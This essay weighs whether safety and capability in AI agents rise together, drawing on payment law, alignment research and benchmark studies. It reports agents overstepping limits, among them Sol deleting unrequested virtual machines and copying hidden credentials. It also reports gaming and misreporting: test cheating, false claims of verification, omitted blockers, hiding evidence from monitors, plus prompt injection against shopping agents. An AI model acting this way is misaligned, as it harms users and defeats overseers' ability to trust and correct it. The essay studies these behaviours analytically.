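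Developers can also reduce approval requests by letting users approve a whole class of actions at once, but this is riskier. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes how the YouTuber Matt Robb asked Muse to sell some of his things on Facebook Marketplace. Muse wrote a template message that included Robb's address. He assumed Muse would check with him before sending it, but he had ticked "allow always" instead of "allow one time", so Muse sent his address to everyone who made an offer. Because Robb had authorised this, a filter for rogue behaviour might not have stopped it.

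Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., found that Muse's Mac app could read all his text messages, although he believed he had denied it access. A Meta executive replied that users have to opt in to message syncing. Aten answered that a design that surprises people this way is bad even if he had clicked something by mistake. He has a point, because an approval that a user doesn't remember giving is weak evidence of what she wanted. It may still count against her in a dispute. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that each Wallet approval creates a record that could help resolve disputes, and that record would help the shop if she had approved the wrong item without reading.

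### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

US law protects people much better against theft than against mistakes by someone they asked to help. Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, a customer who promptly reports a stolen card loses at most $50. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if she gave the card or login to the person who made it. According to the official commentary, if a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave, she is fully liable until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

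Regulators wrote this with people in mind. A bank could argue that an agent is like the co-worker, or that it is only a tool and the customer made the transfer herself. She would bear the loss under either argument.

For credit cards, the outcome depends on whether whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, which is partly a matter of state law. A cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or weren't what she ordered. But if the agent ordered the wrong coffee machine and the shop delivered it, the shop has done nothing wrong, so she depends on its returns policy or on a guarantee such as Link's.

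The hardest case is an agent that obeys a hidden instruction, known as a prompt injection, to pay a criminal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, has taken the view that a transfer is unauthorised if a criminal tricks a customer into revealing her login and then moves the money himself. If he persuades her to send the money, Regulation E generally doesn't protect her. The agent's payment falls between these two cases because the criminal controlled it but the customer's own software sent it, and the rules don't specify which treatment applies.

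When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, three months after the TED interview, Altman advised people to give it only the access it needed and not to use it for important tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*, the user was responsible if something went wrong. OpenAI's US terms at the time limited its liability to $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For someone who had paid $20 a month for a year, the limit was $240, which would cover little of the loss if an agent emptied her bank account.

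Most people with an opinion in SEON's survey expected the company behind the agent to cover losses, so some users may be taking risks they don't know about. Their trust could fall quickly once a few well-publicised victims find out that the terms don't cover them.

A developer could instead promise to refund every loss its agent causes. This would help users judge the agent's safety, which is hard to do from experience when serious errors are rare. If the average loss is $200, refunds cost the developer 40 cents a purchase when the agent errs once in 500 purchases, and $2 when it errs once in 100. A careful developer can therefore afford the promise more easily than a careless one, and offering it would give both a reason to reduce errors. The promise is an imperfect signal of safety, because a rich company might accept large losses for a while to attract customers. Link's guarantee is similar,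 but it gives Meta the same incentive only if Meta ultimately pays for Muse's mistakes.

### Shops can refuse an agent too

A shop can refuse to serve an agent that the user trusts completely. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from shopping on Amazon.com 12 days after Meta launched it. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse altogether.

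Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself as an agent, could reach customers' account pages and order histories, and appeared to capture and store their credentials (The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*). Meta had said at the launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords" (Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*). Both could be right, since Meta's system stores the passwords and the agent uses them without seeing them. A protection that reassures the user may therefore do little to reassure the shop, because another company is still handling its customers' logins.

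Amazon had already sued the start-up Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an agent that shops. It accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). In March 2026, a court temporarily stopped Comet from buying on Amazon. The Paypers reports that an appeals court lifted the order in August, ruling that under federal anti-hacking law the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. The appeals court did not decide whether agents break Amazon's terms of use, which Amazon relied on when it blocked Muse.

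The ruling helps companies that make shopping agents, but its reasoning could hurt their customers. If an agent's visit to a website legally counts as the user's visit, a bank might argue that the agent's payment counts as the user's payment too. Courts needn't accept that argument, because payment law has its own definition of authority.

Amazon's reasons are probably commercial as well as protective. It earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, much of which depends on people looking at its pages, and it has its own shopping agents. If Amazon objected only to agents that hide what they are, it should admit those that identify themselves. OpenAI asks shops to verify its agents by their signed requests, but Amazon still bars them from making purchases, according to Engadget. Delta and United Airlines also ban purchases by agents, and the restaurant booking service Resy has said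 it will delete the accounts of people who use them. Shopify, in contrast, confirmed that Muse would be able to buy through its platform.

Retailers that welcome agents may still block their orders by accident. Altman credited anti-fraud systems with making people comfortable online, but many retailers tuned theirs to stop automated purchases. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI has warned that these systems may decline legitimate orders from agents, which would include its own.

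### Losses that a refund can't reverse

Refunds and substitute card numbers work well for financial losses, because a bank or shop can return the money, but they help much less with other losses.

| What goes wrong | What limits the loss | What the user may still lose |
|---|---|---|
| A shop leaks the card number | One-time card or token | Almost nothing |
| The agent buys the wrong coffee machine | Approval, then a return | Her time, or the price if she can't return it |
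| The agent buys the wrong non-refundable ticket | Approval | The fare |
| The agent deletes a folder | Consent and backups | Files with no backup |
| A web page tricks the agent into sending out a tax document | A check on outgoing data | Her privacy, permanently |

Some of these protections make the product more trustworthy. If Sentinel blocks an attempt to send out the tax document, the user is safer, even though the model would have sent it. A refund makes neither the model nor the product safer. But blocking and refunds can both increase people's trust, so a company that is "gated" on trust, as Altman put it, can gain trust without improving its model. This weakens his argument that a good product has to be a safe one, at least for purchases that the user can return.

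Refunds could increase harms they don't cover, such as the exposure of private documents. A user who knows she will get her money back has less reason to hesitate before connecting her card, and she may then connect her email as well. As Engadget points out, many people have at some time emailed a copy of their ID, a tax document or a medical record, and an agent with access to the mailbox can read all of them.

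That article's writer connected only two accounts outside Meta's own services, for restaurant bookings and music. Muse still tracked prices for her and made a recipe book from her saved videos, and its worst mistake was a disappointing playlist. Restricting access this way protects against losses that can't be refunded, including those a tired user would have approved, but it also means Muse can't answer her email or pay her bills.

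## Does work that makes models safer also make them more useful?

Refunds and spending limits don't change the model. Developers can also train the model to behave better, and the spillover claim is that this training makes it more useful too. The best historical evidence for the claim is the training method that made chatbots usable.

### From alignment research to commercial chatbots

A language model first learns to predict how a text continues, which is different from doing what someone asks. When researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for a story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with more writing assignments.

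In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) treated this as an alignment problem. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. They then adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT.

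The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. InstructGPT's answers also contained invented information about half as often (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the supplied text. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. For these users, alignment work improved the product with much less computing power than building a bigger model would have taken.

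However, InstructGPT mostly improved at following instructions. OpenAI said the work was partly meant to reduce harm and bias, but InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but its answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for toxicity. Following instructions better makes a model more useful and more aligned with its user, but it protects other people only if the user's instructions are harmless.

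Ouyang and colleagues also found that the feedback training made the model worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss known as an alignment tax. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original text prediction into the new training, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. The loss concerned them partly for commercial reasons, because developers may not adopt an alignment method that makes their models much less capable.

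Researchers at Anthropic found that how much ability a model lost through alignment training depended on its size. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reported that modest alignment measures did not harm the performance of large models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of several sizes to be both helpful and harmless. The small ones lost a lot of ability on standard tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when they had to answer without worked examples, and as well as before when they had them. Feedback training also improved the programming of models that had already trained on code.

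Bai and colleagues still found that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. Refusing to help plan a bank robbery, for example, is harmless but unhelpful. A reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and the reverse was also true. Larger reward models trained on both kinds of judgement handled both better. So training can improve a model's average helpfulness and harmlessness together, even though they conflict on particular requests.

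### What has changed since 2022

Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to release a model without alignment training, and companies evidently agreed. OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and its competitors also trained their chatbots on human feedback.

This success made the original comparison less relevant. The 2022 experiments compared a trained model with a raw one, but hardly any company would now sell a raw model as an assistant. Developers today have to decide whether to do more safety work on a model that already follows instructions. The first round of training may have made models more useful because raw models were so hard to use, and nearly everyone benefits from a model that answers the question. Further training may not have the same effect, since teaching a model to refuse borderline chemistry questions,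 for example, doesn't help a chemist.

Developers still commonly train models on human feedback, which can reward flattery, but they now also train them on tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. This has made models much better at programming, but it also rewards them for passing the tests by any means that works.

### One score for capability

If safety and capability were becoming one property, more capable models should also score better on safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked this for dozens of models. The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks (standard tests) in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.

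They first rescaled the results so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. They then combined the 12 results into one score per model:

*capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂*

Here each *z* is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. Principal component analysis chooses the weights that spread the models' scores as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. Benchmarks that distinguish the models well and agree with the others therefore count for more. The single score captured 70.8% of the variation in the models' results. In this sense capability is close to one-dimensional, because a model that is good at mathematics usually also answers medical questions well.

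Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, zero means the rankings are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

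| Safety benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| RMS calibration error | Its confidence matches how often it is right | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to defeat its refusals | −31.4% |
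| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The most capable models were often worse on the other half, which counts against the strict form of the ranking claim.

### Does capability bring safety, or do the tests measure the same thing?

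The high correlations have two possible explanations. Capability may make models safer. A model that knows more will repeat fewer medical myths, which benefits its users whether or not anyone calls this safety. Alternatively, some safety benchmarks may actually measure capability. GPQA, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions. Ren and colleagues included it among the safety benchmarks because researchers have used it to study how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Its correlation with capability was 77.7%, but a better result on GPQA mainly shows that a model knows more science.

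Ren and colleagues stressed the second explanation. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as progress in safety. Their correlations can't show which explanation is right for a given benchmark, and both may be right for TruthfulQA. To find out, one would have to check whether models with higher scores cause fewer serious mistakes when people use them for the same work.

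The Brier score, which is used to measure calibration as a safety property, also rewards accuracy. It averages the squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% confidence to every answer, while another is right 60% of the time and assigns 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, entirely because the first is more accurate. Across the models Ren and colleagues tested, calibration had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy when they used the Brier score, but only 20.1% when they compared confidence directly with the success rate.

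The same data show a small alignment tax. Calibration error was on average 11.5% higher in chat models than in the models without chat training. As a result, how sure a chatbot sounds is a slightly worse guide to which answers need checking.

The strongest negative correlation, between capability and WMDP scores, is less alarming than it looks, because more capable models can be expected to know more. WMDP gives lower scores to models with more dangerous knowledge, so a model that knows a lot of biology does badly even if it would refuse to help a terrorist. Sycophancy is better evidence that capability can come with worse behaviour, because its benchmark measures what models do. That benchmark's correlation with capability was nearly as negative (−65.6%) in models without chat training, so human feedback is unlikely to be the whole cause.

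### Objections to the method

Some of the best objections appeared in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary posted on the forum LessWrong. A commenter called shash42 pointed out that more capable models usually came out later, when developers also knew more about safety, so capability and safety could rise together even if neither improved the other. Choosing a different set of models could also change the result. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't prove causation and may not hold for future models, but defended them as a starting point for finding the safety problems that more capability won't solve.

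Another commenter, nostalgebraist, questioned the use of correlations when the size of the improvement matters too. If 26 models all scored between 70 and 72 on a safety benchmark, in exact order of capability, the correlation would be 100%. But the most capable model would score at most two points higher than the least capable one.

The sample of 26 models is also small. Two unrelated rankings of that many models would show a correlation stronger than 39% in either direction about one time in 20, so the −31.4% for jailbreaks is compatible with no relationship. The evidence is weaker still because models from the same family resemble one another. The results for ETHICS and sycophancy are too strong to dismiss as chance, but all of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the benchmarks test answers rather than an agent's actions.

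### Evidence from newer models and agents

The closest thing to a repeat on newer models is *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 preprint. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability by combining MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with GPQA, which Ren and colleagues had listed as a safety test.

Capability predicted how useful models were much better than how safe they were. More knowledgeable models were better at customer service tasks for an imaginary shop, with a correlation of 60%. But knowledge had a correlation of −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 8% with resisting jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues expanded the group to about 40 models, the two safety correlations became −16% and 34%, though both changes could be due to chance.

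Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety depending on their developer. In the fictional scenarios, Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. This suggests that developers' choices matter, but the study included too few models from each company to show which choices.

Wang and colleagues also show that a trade-off can appear in a small sample and disappear in a larger one. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour tended to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64%. Among 18 models, the correlation was 2%.

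A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. On AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of the 18 models and was one of the least knowledgeable. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model may have been willing to do harm but bad at it. Making such a model more capable would make it less safe, even if it became no more willing to do harm.

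Different kinds of safety are often only weakly correlated, which is a more basic problem for the idea of a single dimension. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses data from Ren and colleagues to compare nine safety benchmarks that are fairly independent of capability. Most barely correlated with one another, except for the three that test jailbreaks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 56 benchmarks. Models' rankings on different tests of the same capability agreed consistently, but their rankings on different tests of refusal, or of bias, often didn't. This doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, since resisting one kind of misuse may be a different skill from resisting another. But if safety is several properties, they can't all be the same property as capability.

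Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Ren and colleagues treated this leaderboard as a measure of alignment, while *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily models choose dangerous tools, uses it as a measure of capability. *PropensityBench* found a correlation of only about 10% between the leaderboard and safety, so the models people liked best were hardly any safer by this test. This is a reason for caution about the market claim, because users who compare answers side by side can't see how a model behaves when it has dangerous tools.

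Most safety benchmarks also provide little information about how much damage a failure would do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. Of these, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass rates or similar binary results, and only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. A pass rate counts emailing the wrong colleague and emptying a bank account as one failure each. Altman's argument is about the second kind of mistake, so a high pass rate is weak evidence that an agent should have access to an account.

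Benchmarks also tend to ignore how often a danger comes up. Yu and colleagues multiplied the rate at which one model failed to refuse harmful requests by how common those requests were in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, but the second kind was also more common, so it would have led to roughly six times as many unrefused requests. Of the benchmarks, 81% tested only for dangers that researchers had already defined, so a developer could improve its scores on all of these without learning anything about a fault that nobody had thought to test for.

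### Are more accurate agents also more reliable?

Two agents with the same success rate, the usual measure of capability, can differ greatly in usefulness if one fails more predictably. Suppose a shopkeeper is choosing between two agents to pay her suppliers, and each completes 90% of her tasks. One always fails at the same ten out of 100, while the other has a 10% chance of failing at any of them. Once she knows which ten the first agent fails at, she can do those herself and leave it the rest, but she has to check everything the second agent does.

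Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 12 measures in four groups:

| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources |
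| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Whether its confidence shows when it is right |
| Safety | How often it breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are |

The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent did every task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the consistency of the outcome is *(2p − 1)²*. An agent that succeeds or fails all five times scores 1, because its outcome is perfectly predictable. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The researchers also made tools fail on purpose and reworded each request in five ways.

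Over the two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on the research tasks. Newer models were better at stating an appropriate level of confidence. On the research tasks, however, the gap in confidence between their right and wrong answers was no more useful for deciding which answers to check. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some still had trouble when the same request was worded differently.

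Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can do a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. If that's right, some of the ability that makes an agent more capable also makes it harder to predict. An agent that always succeeds can't vary in its results, so consistency must eventually improve if accuracy gets close to 100%, but these agents were not yet that accurate.

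Safety improved more than reliability did. Recent models broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks, and each company's most capable models followed the rules best. This is good evidence that capability and user safety can improve together. They improved together partly because the most common violation, charging or refunding the wrong amount, is both a safety failure and an ordinary mistake. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

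Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the researchers used another AI model to judge the violations. They also ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software, and different software might have made the same models more reliable. Still, the results fit what Wu and colleagues heard from developers, who wanted reliability and limits on what agents could do before giving them more autonomy.

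### When a model cheats at its task

Reward hacking is the clearest case in which one fault makes a model both less safe and less useful. A coding agent asked to fix a customer's payment page may change the tests because that is the quickest way to make them pass. The page still doesn't work, the customer thinks it does, and the agent has done something nobody authorised. Training the agent not to do this makes it both better aligned and more useful. So does training it to stay within the scope of its task, which GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably do before OpenAI held it back.

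Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, encountered this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures capability by a "time horizon". It estimates how long each of its software tasks would take a skilled person, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this isn't the time the model spends working. A model with a ten-hour horizon might take much less than ten hours to finish a task that takes a person that long.

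GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic software, as far as METR could detect. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR got very different results depending on how it counted such attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
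|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

How cheating is scored can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If METR leaves out the four tasks with cheating, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. When much of the cheating happens on long tasks, counting it as success keeps the success curve high at those lengths, so the curve falls to 50% only at a much greater task length.

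METR considered none of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's usual method puts Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The 270-hour figure, by contrast, is nearly seven working weeks. METR thought Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared.

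How to score cheating depends on what the score is for. A customer who wants working software should count it as failure, because she didn't get what she asked for. Someone who wants to know what the model could do if it tried honestly should be less certain that cheating counts as failure, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without it. A security researcher may count a successful exploit as evidence of a different capability, because finding a way into hidden code takes skill. Testers therefore have to decide which behaviour is acceptable before they can interpret a capability score.

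The measured alignment tax also depends on how cheating is scored. Suppose OpenAI trained Sol to stop cheating and changed nothing else. Its measured capability would fall hugely on a benchmark that counted cheating as success. Under METR's usual method it wouldn't fall, and it would rise if Sol then solved some of the tasks honestly. A developer that advertises with automatically marked benchmarks could therefore lose sales by making its model more honest, at least until customers noticed that the higher-scoring model didn't do their work properly.

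METR's figures are some of the better evidence on this point, but they have limits. METR noted that the wording of a task and the instructions around it can affect how often a model cheats, so customers may see more or less cheating than METR did. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

Customers can only complain about cheating they notice. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults of this kind, because they could have learned to evade detection. A developer under pressure from customers could train away the visible cheating and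 be left with a model that cheats more carefully, which nobody could detect from sales figures alone.

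## When does making an agent safer make it less useful?

A coding agent that doesn't fake its test results is both safer and more useful. But customers also want an agent that keeps going when a task gets hard, and an agent that keeps trying to get past obstacles may also go past its user's limits. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, but cancelled the release on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to The Wall Street Journal. According to Digital Trends, the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is done. But it could carry on without asking the user for permission, sometimes turned to outside tools or services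 when that was unsafe, and gave less reliable accounts of what it had done.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." OpenAI launched its Dots agents the next day, as CBS News reported, but without GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, remained the most capable model OpenAI sold.

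News reports of the cancellation don't say how often GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved, but OpenAI has described similar faults in more detail for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had Sol and the older GPT-5.5 continue from the same points in records of its staff's coding work, and used an automated monitor to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Sol reached level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI says the rates were still low.

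In one case, a user allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When Sol couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later admitted that unsaved work might be lost. In another case, when a job couldn't read its files, Sol searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to another machine to get the job running. Sol also wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't.

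In the first two cases, Sol was trying to do what the user had asked. OpenAI suspects greater persistence was part of the cause, and it saw more of this behaviour when the model's standing instructions emphasised persistence. It says Sol tends to treat any action as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it.

### How training can reward overstepping

Suppose a developer trains an agent on thousands of automatically graded tasks. The agent earns one point if its work passes the tests and nothing if it stops early. In some tasks, a file it needs is locked, and using somebody else's password gives it an 80% chance of success. (These numbers are invented.) Stopping to ask earns nothing because there is no user to answer. This training reinforces whatever behavior gets the file open.

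The developer could deduct two points whenever a checker catches the agent exceeding its authority. If the checker catches a quarter of these cases, using the password still earns 0.8 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.3 points on average, which is better than stopping. The table compares some ways to make stopping the better choice, assuming the checker also wrongly flags 5% of attempts that stay within the rules.

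| Change to the training | Points for using the password | Points for stopping | The agent gives up on permitted work if its chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.3 | 0 | 10% |
| Award 0.4 points for stopping | 0.3 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Double the penalty | −0.2 | 0 | 20% |
| Catch half of the violations | −0.2 | 0 | 10% |

Rewarding the agent for stopping makes it leave the password alone, but the agent also becomes lazy again and abandons permitted tasks that it had nearly an even chance of completing. A heavier penalty has the same effect, but milder. Only the better checker restrains the agent without making it give up more often. So the trade-off Jain described exists partly because developers are bad at telling legitimate persistence from overstepping, and it should shrink if they get better at it.

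The example is simplified, since models don't calculate expected points in this way. They learn habits in training, which they may carry into different situations. Still, the example suggests that OpenAI would need graders that reliably recognise correct behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company planned to look for the root cause, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

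OpenAI also treats too much restraint as a fault. The GPT-5.6 system card includes a test for agents that ask permission when the request was already clear, which OpenAI regards as a way of avoiding the task. This is reasonable because people quickly stop reading approval requests, but it means the agent has to judge which questions are worth asking.

Another of OpenAI's tests checks whether a coding agent can finish a hard task without overwriting changes the user makes in the meantime. Sol scored 0.83 for leaving the user's changes alone, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Both scored 0.44 for leaving them alone and also completing the task correctly, so the combined score alone would not show any difference between them. If these scores are shares of tasks, Sol was slightly more likely to overwrite the user's changes, but it correctly completed 53% of the tasks in which it left them alone,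 compared with 50% for GPT-5.5.

### Two readings of the cancellation

Altman could fairly cite this case to support the argument he made at TED. GPT-6.1 Astra could do more than its predecessor, but OpenAI still judged it unfit to sell. Most customers would share OpenAI's reasons, since they wouldn't want an agent that deletes the wrong machine or misreports its work.

But the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence that the market rewards safety, because OpenAI may have been thinking of its customers, the authorities or the danger itself. It cancelled the model based on internal tests, before customers could refuse it. In the same weeks, OpenAI was disclosing that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Engadget, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight.

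The case is stronger evidence against the claim that safety and capability always rank models in the same order, since capability rose while safety fell. Someone could reply that a task doesn't count as completed if the model exceeded the user's authority to do it, so the model wasn't really more capable. METR had the same problem when scoring cheating. But Jain treated the reduction in laziness as a real improvement, and customers would presumably have noticed it too.

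OpenAI's other recent models don't show a steady trade-off either:

| Model | Change in capability | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | More persistent than GPT-5.5 | More likely to go beyond the user's intent |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | More capable than Sol | Better at staying within scope |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled 28 September | Better at finishing complex tasks than GPT-6 Astra | Worse at staying within scope and at reporting its work |
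| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional projects | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles |

GPT-6 Astra is the best counterexample to Jain's remark. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI credits changes throughout the model's training, from the initial data to the grading in later stages.

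These are OpenAI's own tests, however, and the same overview says GPT-6 Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on that reasoning, so flags could have fallen partly because misbehaviour became harder to see. OpenAI thinks the model really is less likely to break security and safety restrictions. But in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack on a software supplier (Mint).

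OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. If GPT-6.2 Astra was the replacement, the safety problems delayed OpenAI's flagship by 17 to 47 days, depending on when in October it had meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also lost whatever it had spent on the cancelled version. It still released another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, according to OpenAI's *Recent news*.

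The new model's remaining fault concerns honesty. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, a problem covered under "Blocker Deception" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI therefore seems to have corrected the overstepping better than the reporting. The good results also call for some caution, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

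Honest reporting doesn't seem to make an agent less useful. A customer can use a report that the equation is unverified, whereas a false report may lead her to build on a mistake. More capable models aren't always less honest either. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented how much work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. When a model does become less honest, it is probably because its graders couldn't tell a true report from a convincing false one. Jain's remark that "anything" to do with safety involves a trade-off therefore seems too broad, although it describes persistence and scope well.

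### Breaking rules to hit a target

Sol exceeded its authority when something went wrong in an ordinary task. Agents may be more likely to do so if someone judges them by a target they can't reach within the rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests this with ODCV-Bench.

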